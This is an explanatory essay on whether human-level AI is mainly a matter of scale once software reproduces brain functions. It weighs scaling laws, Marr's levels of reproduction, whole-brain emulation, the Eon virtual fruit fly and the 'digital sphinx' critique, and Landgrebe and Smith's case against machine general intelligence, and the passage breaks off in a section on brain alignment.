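# Whether human-level AI is mainly a matter of scale once software reproduces brain functions

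## The argument and its premises

According to the scale argument, once software reproduces some function of a biological brain, reaching human-level AI is mainly a matter of making such software bigger. Human-level AI means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do, though researchers disagree about how to measure that.

Perhaps the barest statement of the argument is *Trying to understand the root of the disagreement*, a post from about 2024 by nooses, a user of the blogging site Steemit. Nooses claims that if software can reproduce a brain's function "on any scale", then human-level intelligence is "mainly a matter of scaling". Given the history of computing, nooses expects AI systems to keep growing exponentially. Seeing AI reproduce some aspect of human reasoning was therefore enough to convince nooses that AI would eventually reproduce all of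 it. The post adds little beyond an analogy with the Wright brothers and the remark that human geniuses already exist.

The short forum post has no authority, but it is useful because its wording is so compressed that the gaps are easy to find. People with more authority have drawn the same inference. In 2008 the neuroscientist Henry Markram was running a computer simulation of a sliver of rat brain, about 10,000 neurons, at a university in Lausanne. Lehrer (2008), in *Out of the Blue*, quotes him on what remained: "Now we just have to scale it up."

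### What gets bigger

Most of today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and, after a simple adjustment, passes one number to units in the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large network has many billions of them. Researchers borrowed the idea from nerve cells, but the resemblance is loose. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb objects that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all."

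The network's parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. The network processes a large stock of examples, a formula measures how wrong its outputs are, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error. The program makes those changes and moves on to the next examples, repeating the process a very large number of times. When people use the trained network, the parameters stay fixed and the network computes an output for each new input. Training and use have separate computing requirements, so a machine can be big enough to run a human-level network but far too small to train one in a reasonable time.

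Engineers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. They give a machine's speed in FLOP per second and the computation used for training in total FLOP. Markram's machine ran at 22.8 trillion FLOP per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a full day.

Architecture is how a learning system's units are arranged and how information passes between them. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the picture. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the calculation for each word can draw on many other words in the text. Scale is the quantity of computation, parameters and training data, with the architecture held fixed. This condition matters because in practice laboratories enlarge and redesign their systems at the same time.

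A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's score or error from its scale. To get one, researchers train a series of networks of the same design at increasing sizes and fit a curve to the errors. A common form is

L = E + a · C⁻ᵇ

where L is the error, C is the training computation in FLOP, and E, a and b come out of the fit. E is a floor that no amount of computation removes. If b were 0.05, ten times the computation would shrink the part of the error above the floor by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase would take 11 percent off what was left. The curve concerns error on a particular kind of data. One cannot read off from it at what error a network will be able to plan a research programme.

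In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network. The returns to size did not shrink or turn negative, although many people had expected them to. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern (2020) took this as evidence that networks acquire new abilities as data and computation grow. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that scaling appeals to companies because they can be fairly sure of getting something for money spent on enlarging a known recipe, but not for money spent on research.

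### Four premises

With these terms in hand, one can write the scale argument out in full.

1. Reproduction premise: some existing software reproduces some function of a biological brain.
2. Extension premise: the same kind of software, made larger and without an essentially new design, would perform the other functions of the human brain too.
3. Size premise: the amount of scale this takes is finite, people can roughly estimate it, and it is within reach of real machines.
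4. Growth premise: the computing power that goes into AI will keep growing fast enough to reach that amount.

Conclusion: human-level AI is mainly a matter of scale, and it will arrive when the machines are big enough.

The post by nooses states only the reproduction premise and the growth premise. The extension premise is implicit in "if software can do this, then the rest is scaling", but nooses gives no reason for it. The size premise is missing.

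The missing extension premise is the bigger problem. A pocket calculator reproduces one function of the brain, arithmetic, and does it far better than any person. A calculator a billion times larger could multiply longer numbers but would be no closer to writing a letter. The phrase "on any scale" makes the problem worse because, read literally, it covers reproducing the function of a single cell. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) describes how neuroscientists trained an artificial network to imitate one biological neuron. Few people would infer human-level AI from that result alone, since a brain also depends on how its neurons connect.

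A defender can reasonably reply that engineers build a calculator for one job, whereas a neural network learns its job from examples, and the same learning procedure might work for any other job. Sutskever's own history gives this some support. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2020 episode *Ilya Sutskever*, he recalled how he came to believe in large networks around 2010. He reasoned that a person can recognise an object in a tenth of a second, during which neurons fire only about ten times, so a large ten-layer network trained on enough examples should be able to do the same. His main doubt was whether anyone had enough computing power to train it. He and two colleagues then built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the present boom in neural networks.

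That inference succeeded, but it went from object recognition in people to object recognition in software, so it didn't need the extension premise. Sutskever's comments about language on the same podcast are more relevant. He said that researchers had once used a separate architecture for every small language problem, but that by 2020 a single one, the transformer, had replaced them all. He thought the same might happen in vision. This is evidence that one design can take on many functions, but it only concerns functions that researchers had already tried, while the extension premise also covers all the others.

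As for the size premise, growth by itself gives no date. Suppose computing power doubles every d years, that C₀ is the amount available now, and that human-level AI takes an amount N. The wait is then

t = d · log₂(N / C₀)

With a doubling every year, a thousandfold shortfall takes about ten years to close and a millionfold shortfall about twenty. Because the time grows with the logarithm of N, an estimate of N that is too low by a factor of a thousand makes the forecast only about ten years too early. The forecast fails if growth stops before machines reach the required size, or if N is infinite, meaning that some function never appears at any size.

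Markram, unlike nooses, offered some support for every premise. He could compare the simulated circuit with recordings from rat tissue. He regarded the circuit, a neocortical column, as the basic unit of the cortex, with much the same structure in mice and in people, so that adding columns would produce a larger brain. Lehrer also reports Markram's estimates that simulating a human brain would require about 500 petabytes of data and, with the chips of the time, about $3 billion worth of electricity a year. Markram expected to model a complete human brain on one machine within ten years if computing kept up its exponential pace and became more energy-efficient. Ten years passed without such a model, but the missed date does not show which premise was wrong, which is one reason to examine them separately.

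### Two readings of "mainly"

Even if all four premises are true, it is unclear what "mainly a matter of scale" means. It could mean that today's design would reach human level if it were made large enough, or that scaling is most of the remaining work but some new designs are also necessary.

People often treat evidence that scale contributed most of the progress as evidence that scale is sufficient. Suppose people score 90 out of 100 on a test. An old design scores 30 when small and improves as it grows, but never gets past 70. Then someone invents a new design that scores 90 at the size where the old one reached 70. Scale contributed 40 of the 60 points gained, or two thirds, and the new design contributed the other 20. Progress was therefore mainly a matter of scale, but the old design would have stayed at least 20 points below the human score no matter how large it grew.

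Leading researchers tend to distinguish the larger-share reading from the claim that scale is sufficient. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Big Technology that it is not yet known whether enlarging existing ideas will be enough or whether one or two big innovations are missing. If pushed, he would bet that innovations are missing, and he named better memory, long-term planning and continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training ends) as places to look. He was still sure that large models will be a key component of the final system. His views are compatible with the larger-share reading but hard to reconcile with confidence that scale is sufficient.

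Sutskever went further when he spoke to Patel. He said that a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything, and he called the field "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people do. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt. His judgement deserves somewhat less weight because it dates from late 2025 and his company was betting on new ideas, but his doubts about scale are still worth taking seriously because he had done as much as anyone to establish the case for large networks.

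Sutskever also raised a difficulty with the word "scaling". Laboratories first enlarged pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge stock of existing data. They then moved much of their computation to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a score for each attempt guides the changes to its parameters. He found it ambiguous whether this was more scaling or a new method that happens to use a lot of computation. If proponents count every new method that uses more computation as scaling, almost no outcome could prove them wrong.

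### Copying the whole brain

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out an argument for human-level AI that avoids the step from part to whole. His "emulation argument" has three premises: the human brain is a machine; before long people will have the capacity to emulate this machine; and if they emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level. Emulation here means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to replicate its approximate patterns of behaviour, and "before long" means within centuries.

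Chalmers supports the claim that the brain is a machine by pointing to biology, where every organ appears to be a system of parts that interact according to laws. He argues that it can be emulated because a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes. The last premise is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone and sets aside whether the emulation would be conscious. Critics have attacked each step. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more than machines, and John Searle argued that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. But a copy of the whole brain includes whatever design each function needs, so it is no objection that memory or planning might need a different design from vision.

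Software that matches a brain on some task without copying its neurons is not a partial emulation, so the success of language models gives the emulation argument little support. Emulation also does not lead past human level by itself. Chalmers notes that beyond a certain point, making an emulation more faithful does not make it more intelligent, whereas nooses expects the limits of AI to lie well beyond the best human.

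Chalmers also shows that one can expect human-level AI while rejecting the scale argument. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but thought the main bottleneck was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He wrote this before AlexNet, and his description of the field has aged badly, but the logical point still holds. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* reports that Sutskever also appealed to the brain in a 2025 speech in Toronto. He said the brain is a biological computer and asked why a digital one could not do the same things. This is a reason to think human-level AI is possible, but it doesn't show whether today's designs only need to be scaled up.

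### Brain-sized hardware and brain-like learning

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) made an early attempt to combine a hardware forecast with a theory of learning. He began with the size premise. He took the brain to have about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections per neuron, each carrying 100 signals a second at 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. His lower figure, 10¹⁴, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec's calculation based on the retina. If processor speed kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

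Bostrom thought that, besides hardware, a machine would need rich sensory input, which cameras and microphones could supply, and the right learning rules and an adequate initial architecture, which he hoped to take from neuroscience within about fifteen years. His optimism rested on biological evidence that in effect supports the extension premise. In one experiment on newborn ferrets, researchers rerouted visual signals to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one kind of tissue can learn such different jobs, the brain may depend on a few general learning rules rather than a separate inborn design for each function.

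Bostrom acknowledged exceptions. People who lose the hippocampus can no longer form new memories of facts and events, and no other region takes over. Whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people but lack human-level abstract thought, so cortex size alone cannot explain it. Bostrom guessed that a few simple differences in the human cortex explain the gap. If he was right, human-level AI would still need some design work beyond scale, though perhaps not much.

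Bostrom's hardware forecast held up well. In a 2005 postscript, he recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, above the lower estimate of the brain's raw speed, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This shows that a computer can match an estimate of the brain's speed without running anything intelligent, but it does not refute Bostrom, who had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines that powerful.

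On software, Bostrom wrote in 1998 that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well, and he looked to the brain for something better. Backpropagation later trained AlexNet, GPT-3 and their successors. An existing technique became powerful with far more computation and data, which proponents of scale can fairly cite as support. But AlexNet was a convolutional network and GPT-3 a transformer, an architecture that did not exist in 1998.

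## What it means to reproduce a brain function

People use "reproduce" for at least three different achievements, and success at one can be poor evidence of success at the others. The reproduction premise looks like the safest of the four premises, since even a pocket calculator seems to satisfy it, but that depends on which achievement is meant.

### Three senses of "reproduce"

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. The top level covers what the device computes and why. The middle level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm that turns one into the other. The bottom level covers the physical parts that carry out the algorithm.

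Marr's simplest example was a cash register. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Someone who buys nothing should pay nothing, and adding nothing to the basket should not change the total. The register can add in decimal or binary, using gears or transistors.

He treated the retina, the sheet of light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, in the same way. He described one part of its job with the formula

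∇²G * I

I is the image, given as the brightness at each point. G is a blur, which replaces each point with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. ∇² measures how much a point differs from its immediate surroundings. A simplified version in one dimension, without the blur, adds a pixel's two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel itself. For a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 that continues the same way at both ends, the results are 0, 0, 40, −40, 0, 0. They are zero where the brightness is even and switch from positive to negative where the dark part meets the bright part.

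The retina filters the image in a way that makes edges easy to find, but strictly speaking it doesn't detect them. Marr thought that cells in the visual cortex do that by finding the places where the values in the filtered image change sign.

Behavioural reproduction means that the software gives the same outputs as the brain part for the same inputs, whatever happens inside. For example, Graham Nudd of Hughes Research Laboratories built Marr's group a silicon chip that did the filtering Marr thought the retina does, at the speed of a television picture. If Marr was right, the chip reproduced part of the retina's behaviour.

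Mechanistic reproduction means that the software also carries out the same intermediate steps. In the retina, some cells respond to the light at one spot, others pool the light over a wider area, and cells further along carry something like the difference. A program that subtracted a wide average of the light from a narrow one would follow roughly the same steps. Another program could produce practically identical output by breaking the whole image into waves, rescaling each wave and putting the image back together, but its intermediate steps would not correspond to anything in the eye.

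In structural emulation, researchers would map every cell and connection in one particular retina, give each simulated cell a rule for responding to its inputs, and run the simulation. They wouldn't need to know the formula for the retina's filtering. If the map and rules were good enough, the simulation would reproduce the filtering, along with any defects that eye had.

These senses roughly match Marr's levels, except that structural emulation copies the wiring of the bottom level and not the biological material. Marr accepted that people with different interests will want different levels. He was satisfied with the formula, but a physiologist would want to know how the retina computes it, and a chemist who studies receptors would hardly recognise it as a description of the retina. So it is fair to say that Nudd's chip reproduces a brain function, but a larger version would only do more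 of the same job, as a larger pocket calculator would.

Behavioural reproduction also needs a range of inputs. Let f(x) be the brain part's output for input x, and g(x) the software's. The two match if

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D

where ε is the error one is willing to accept and D is the set of inputs that count. Claims of success usually mention something like ε and leave D vague. Marr described a case from early AI where D turned out to be the problem. Around 1970, programs became fairly good at interpreting pictures of matte white blocks against a black background. Researchers hoped to generalise the methods to ordinary scenes, but this didn't work.

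### The virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from a very simple model of a neuron and a map of the fly's neural connections, including how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. He took this as good news for the feasibility of full emulation. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, and eventually a human brain. Much like Henry Markram's old plan for the rat brain, this plan relies on scale to get from a small copied brain to a large one.

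The brain model was already two years old. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from a connectome, a map of neurons and the connections between them, which other researchers had traced from electron microscope images of an adult fly's brain. Each simulated neuron follows the same rule:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

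Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest, and g is the input from other neurons. When a neuron fires, g in each downstream neuron quickly rises (if the connection excites) or falls (if it inhibits) by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse, or contact point, between the two. This change then fades within a few milliseconds. A neuron fires and resets when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. The researchers were free to tune only the 0.275. The rest came from the connectome, from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and from earlier measurements and models.

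They tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the simulation, switching on the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire. The team then used the model to predict what would happen if they switched on other types of neuron one at a time, and checked the predictions in live flies bred so that light would activate a chosen type. The model predicted that 11 of the 106 types would trigger the movement, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

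That is 101 correct out of 106, but guessing "no" every time would have got 92. The model's surprising predictions are more convincing. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding except when the sugar was strong, and experiments on live flies confirmed both results. The team also tested the model on the circuit for cleaning the antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell there, with 103 and 78 synapses, and imaging confirmed the model's prediction that only the first group would activate it strongly.

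Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 percent were correct. Excluding the 106 predictions in the screen, 84 percent were correct. Andregg's "91% behavior accuracy" is almost certainly the 91 percent figure. If so, it measures how often a brain model without a body correctly predicted the effects of particular neurons, not how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

As a control, the team randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections while keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled strengths, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

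For these two reflexes, the model comes reasonably close to mechanistic reproduction, since it often gets the neurons between input and output right as well as the output itself. But every simulated neuron is silent until something drives it, so neurons that work by releasing others from inhibition have nothing to release. One such type, Phantom, triggers feeding movements in live flies but has no effect in the model. The model also leaves out internal states such as hunger, and chemical signals that spread beyond the synapses.

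Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company joined this brain to a body. The program repeats four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world activates matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, computes its response over 15 milliseconds.
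3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into simple commands. Two pairs of neurons steer, another sets forward speed, another starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
4. Controllers in the body model turn these commands into movements of a physically simulated body with 87 joints. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

Much of the result depends on the third and fourth steps. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect the body, and the company admits that these choices were somewhat arbitrary. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain, and Eon used a handful. The walking comes from controllers that engineers had trained separately to imitate real flies. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the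 engine. That is reasonable as engineering, but it means that the simulated brain does not operate the legs.

The post describes other limits too. Activity in the visual system looks impressive in the video but is "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects behaviour. Learning, hunger, arousal and hormones are largely missing. The 15-millisecond step may be too slow for some behaviours, and the simulated body cannot yet flee from a looming object, although the brain model activates neurons involved in escape. The company also says the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

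Critics focused on how little the video depends on the brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique that appeared online within two weeks, points out that the result would look much the same if a three-line script replaced the connectome: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body that can already walk can turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a proper step. Carboncopies promotes research on brain emulation, so it had no obvious reason to play down a real success.

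Eon's model has no nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, and a newer connectome that covers both the brain and the nerve cord suggests that this is a large omission. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the neurobiologist Rachel Wilson, who worked on the connectome, explains that most neurons that control a body part get their strongest input from sensors in that part. She thinks these local loops probably drive most actions, while the brain's cognitive regions act more like supervisors. However, Wilson's team inferred influence from anatomy, and the loops still need to be tested in live flies.

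### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington released a deliberately absurd model as a warning. It connected a worm's brain to a fly's body. eLife published the paper, *The digital sphinx*, in August.

The group simulated the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, with connection strengths taken from its connectome. The simulated fly body had 148 sensors reporting the angles and movements of its legs and body. The group wired these at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or chemicals. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's six legs. The group trained only this network and left the worm's connections unchanged. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded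 the network for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies.

The hybrid walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and leg coordination, but Brunton and colleagues call it biologically meaningless. Worms wriggle and have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in its whole nervous system. The activity of the simulated neurons no longer had any connection with what those cells do in a worm.

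Their explanation is that the worm connectome served as a reservoir, a fixed network whose activity is varied enough for a trained network to pick out almost any pattern needed. All the learning took place in the trained network. They expected a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the connectome.

But they didn't run that test. One reviewer asked them to replace the connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some simpler system, and see whether the fly still walked. The same reviewer said that copying a short stretch of behaviour may be easy, and that the warning applies to any model with many trained parameters, regardless of the training method. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network might have been using a real rhythm in the worm's circuits.

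A third reviewer went further and doubted that the model was meaningless. Simple circuits that generate rhythms probably drive a fly's walking, and the hybrid may have found a rhythm in the worm and translated it into steps, much as a fly's circuits do. If so, this approach might fail for behaviours that aren't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. The reviewer also asked how the group would have known that the model was bad if they hadn't built it to be bad. The same walk would have looked like a success if the model had used a fly brain and sensible input wiring.

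The paper doesn't answer that question, but Shiu and colleagues' experiments suggest part of an answer. The researchers scrambled the wiring, which made the behaviour disappear, and checked predictions about individual neurons against live animals. Neither Eon's embodied fly nor the sphinx has passed comparable tests as a whole. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia research campus, says any random network attached to the same body model in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who now runs engineering at Eon, partly agreed, telling the magazine that the virtual fly isn't a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

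The sphinx was built differently from Eon's system. Eon's engineers linked outputs to neurons with known roles in real flies, while the Washington group let training find whatever worked. Even so, the sphinx shows that walking like a fly doesn't prove a system has captured how a fly works. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, neuroscientist and writer Mineault (2026) found the same gap between behavior and mechanism in hobbyists' demonstrations that September. In one, a fly connectome plays a video game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Its maker acknowledged that he had overtrained it on a single track, that it couldn't play others and that it made little use of its visual input.

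### How the meaning shifts

The scale argument's reproduction premise is easy to satisfy in the weak, behavioural sense. The sphinx satisfies it for walking, a script nearly satisfies it for the sequence in Eon's video, and language models satisfy it for a great deal of writing. Because the premise is so easy to satisfy in this sense, doing so gives little support to the extension premise.

One can put this in terms of probability. Let X be the extension premise, and E the observation that some software reproduces one brain function. On seeing E, one should multiply the odds of X by

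P(E | X) / P(E | not X)

A match that would be easy to achieve whether or not X were true is weak evidence for X. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a weak match would turn up 95 times in 100 if X were true and 90 times in 100 if it were false. Seeing one would raise the odds of X by about 6 percent. Now suppose a match that follows the brain's own steps would turn up 40 times in 100 if X were true but only 4 times in 100 if it were false. Seeing one would raise the odds tenfold.

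Good copies in the strong, mechanistic senses would be better evidence of whether the approach extends, but few exist, and the best-tested one here covers two reflexes in a fly. How far a copy supports extending the approach also depends on whether the rest of the brain uses the same mechanism. A perfect mechanistic copy of the retina would help little with planning. A copy of a patch of mammalian cortex would be more relevant if Nick Bostrom was right that the cortex applies a few general learning rules to many tasks. The fly model is a poor guide to this because it contains almost no learning. As Mineault notes, a fly's wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and drives most of its behaviour, while learning plays a much larger role in mammalian cortex.

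Switching between senses of "reproduce" can make the scale argument look better than it is. Software that writes like a person achieves behavioural reproduction, but not mechanistic reproduction or structural emulation. Someone may conclude from it that software can do what brain tissue does, and then reason that the rest of the brain is only more tissue. That second step requires mechanistic reproduction or structural emulation.

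One could avoid the switch by using structural emulation throughout, as Markram and Andregg do, but then scale is only part of the remaining work. Researchers also have to scan each larger brain. Mineault reports that the first version of the fly connectome took 33 person-years of manual correction. A mouse brain, which is Eon's target, has about 500 times as many neurons, so correcting its connectome at the same rate would take about 16,500 person-years, although better software should reduce this a lot. A connectome also leaves out each synapse's exact strength and delay and each neuron's electrical properties, which researchers have to measure or guess.

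Such details may matter less in larger brains. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that in a brain of 100 neurons each one has a specialized role, but that with 100,000 they become more interchangeable and the pattern of connections matters more. Artificial networks tolerate a lot of damage and noise, and the commenter expected brains to be at least as robust. Another reader objected that networks tolerate errors when the errors are independent, whereas leaving out a type of chemical signal introduces the same error everywhere. About a millionth of a gram of LSD in the brain, for example, is enough to change how a person thinks. The first commenter replied that LSD visibly affects even small groups of neurons in a dish, so small experiments could catch errors of that kind. Both points seem right but limited, and nobody has yet emulated a large enough brain to tell which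 matters more.

### Whether only behaviour matters

A forecaster can reply that mechanism doesn't matter, because human-level AI is a claim about what machines can do. An employer who replaces an accountant with a program has no reason to care whether the program adds up figures the way neurons do. The computer scientist William Rapaport takes this view of AI's aims in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), where he quotes another computer scientist, Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport distinguishes between simulating a behaviour, which only requires computing the same function, and emulating it, which requires using the same procedure. He thinks most AI researchers aim to simulate.

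Marr had also written about feathers, but he drew a different lesson. He thought that nobody could understand flight by studying feathers alone, because it takes aerodynamics to make sense of them. The two remarks are compatible. The builders of aeroplanes could ignore feathers because they had some grasp of lift and drag, so tests on a small wing gave them reasons to expect something of a larger one. The sphinx gives no such reasons, because even its makers can't say which part of the worm's activity, if any, made the walking possible.

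The forecaster's reply is correct about the conclusion. Software that did all of a person's intellectual work would count as human-level AI even if it had nothing in common with a brain, so it would be a mistake to require that software reproduce the brain's mechanisms before accepting that conclusion.

This reply changes the argument, though. If only behaviour matters, "software reproduces a brain function" means only that software does a task people can also do, and the fact that the function belongs to a brain no longer supports the extension premise. Support has to come from how many tasks one design can learn and how well it handles tasks it wasn't trained on. Ilya Sutskever's observation that one architecture replaced many in language processing is evidence of this kind.

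Behaviour can also be much better evidence than the sphinx suggests, provided that D is large. Take a patch of image ten pixels by ten, with each pixel either black or white. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patches, or about 10³⁰, and no computer could store a table listing the correct response to each. A program of modest size that gets them all right must be exploiting some regularity in the task. The wider the range of inputs on which software matches people, the fewer cheap tricks could explain the match, and the more reason there is to expect it to continue a little beyond the range that anyone has tested. The sphinx matched a few recordings of one rhythmic movement, so a cheap trick could explain it easily. A system that succeeds at thousands of unrelated tasks, many of them new to it, is a different matter even if its insides remain a mystery. (Researchers can also compare the internal activity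 of AI models with recordings from brains, which is evidence about mechanism.)

So a defender of the scale argument does best to accept the behavioural sense of "reproduce" openly and argue from the range of functions that software reproduces, rather than from a single function, as nooses did.

### Whether brain functions can be computed at all

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur and researcher Jobst Landgrebe oppose the argument and think that no machine will ever reach general human intelligence. They first set out this thesis in a book, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends it against critics. Part of the essay disputes the evidence from AI benchmarks, and the rest concerns what mathematics can model.

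Their main idea is ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5 percent a round. But a typical gambler's wealth changes by a factor of √(1.5 × 0.6), about 0.949, so it shrinks by about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the starting stake, while the typical gambler has about half a percent of that stake left.

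Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning relies on the future resembling the past. A model's average error in training predicts its later error only if later cases come from the same distribution. People and their surroundings are complex systems that keep producing situations unlike earlier ones, so a low training error does not guarantee good performance in the world. They conclude that no adequate sample of human intelligence is possible.

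Landgrebe and Smith consider two replies. One appeals to a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. They answer that the theorem assumes a fixed function on a fixed range, and shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. They are right, and the theorem gives little support to the case for scale, because it would hold even if human-level AI needed a network too large to build.

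The other reply resembles Chalmers's case for emulation, but rests on the physicist David Deutsch's proposed principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the governing equation and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and couldn't predict an open environment.

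They claim that nobody can obtain the model needed to compute the behaviour of a complex system such as the brain. They explicitly do not claim that this behaviour would be uncomputable once someone knew the system's dynamics. They also accept that computers can run partial models, and count language models' mostly correct grammar as an example. They can therefore accept the reproduction premise for some functions, but they reject the extension premise and the hope of emulating a whole brain.

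The weak step in the argument is from "no guarantee" to "impossible". A method with no guarantee of success may still succeed often. People have no guarantee either, because their experience comes from the same changing world, and they make plenty of mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith say that people can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But they are materialists, so on their own view a physical system does this without anyone having written down a mathematical model of it. They need to explain why evolution could produce such a system and training could not. The lack of ergodicity doesn't explain this, since evolution was also shaped only by past environments. Their objection about a single course of events has a similar problem, because a simulated brain, like a biological one, wouldn't have to predict its environment perfectly to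 be intelligent.

Rapaport's 2023 reply addresses the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, not the newer essay, but most of his points apply to both. He distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. He says Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, but their evidence supports only the first. Computer scientists have a proof by contradiction that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof and rely instead on the opinions of eminent physicists.

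Rapaport also questions whether a model has to be perfect. A self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Every model leaves things out, including people's mental models, and an agent that tried to take everything into account couldn't act. Human intelligence also varies, so a machine only has to fall within the human range and doesn't need to copy any particular person. This fits the behavioural sense of reproduction, in which the size of ε is a practical matter.

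Rapaport does not support the scale argument, however. In 2023 he agreed that statistical learning by neural networks would probably not be enough on its own, and he wanted to combine it with older methods that represent knowledge and reasoning explicitly. He compared Landgrebe and Smith to people who say that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder can be long enough. The ladder in this comparison is statistical learning, and people who think that today's designs need only more scale are still relying on it.

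## Whether larger AI models become more like brains

Engineers don't design language models or image classifiers to copy neurons, but these networks could still come to work somewhat like brains if a hard task has only a few good solutions. If the resemblance also grew with size, it would support the scale argument in a way that matching behaviour alone can't, because enlarging a network would also bring it closer to the mechanism behind the brain's other functions. Researchers test this idea by comparing the activity inside networks with recordings from brains.

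### Scoring a network against a brain

Brain similarity is how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. Papers usually call it "brain alignment" or "neural alignment". In a typical vision experiment, researchers show a monkey some images while electrodes record its neurons. They then feed the same images to a network and save the activity of one layer. Using most of the images, they fit a linear map for each neuron:

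ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

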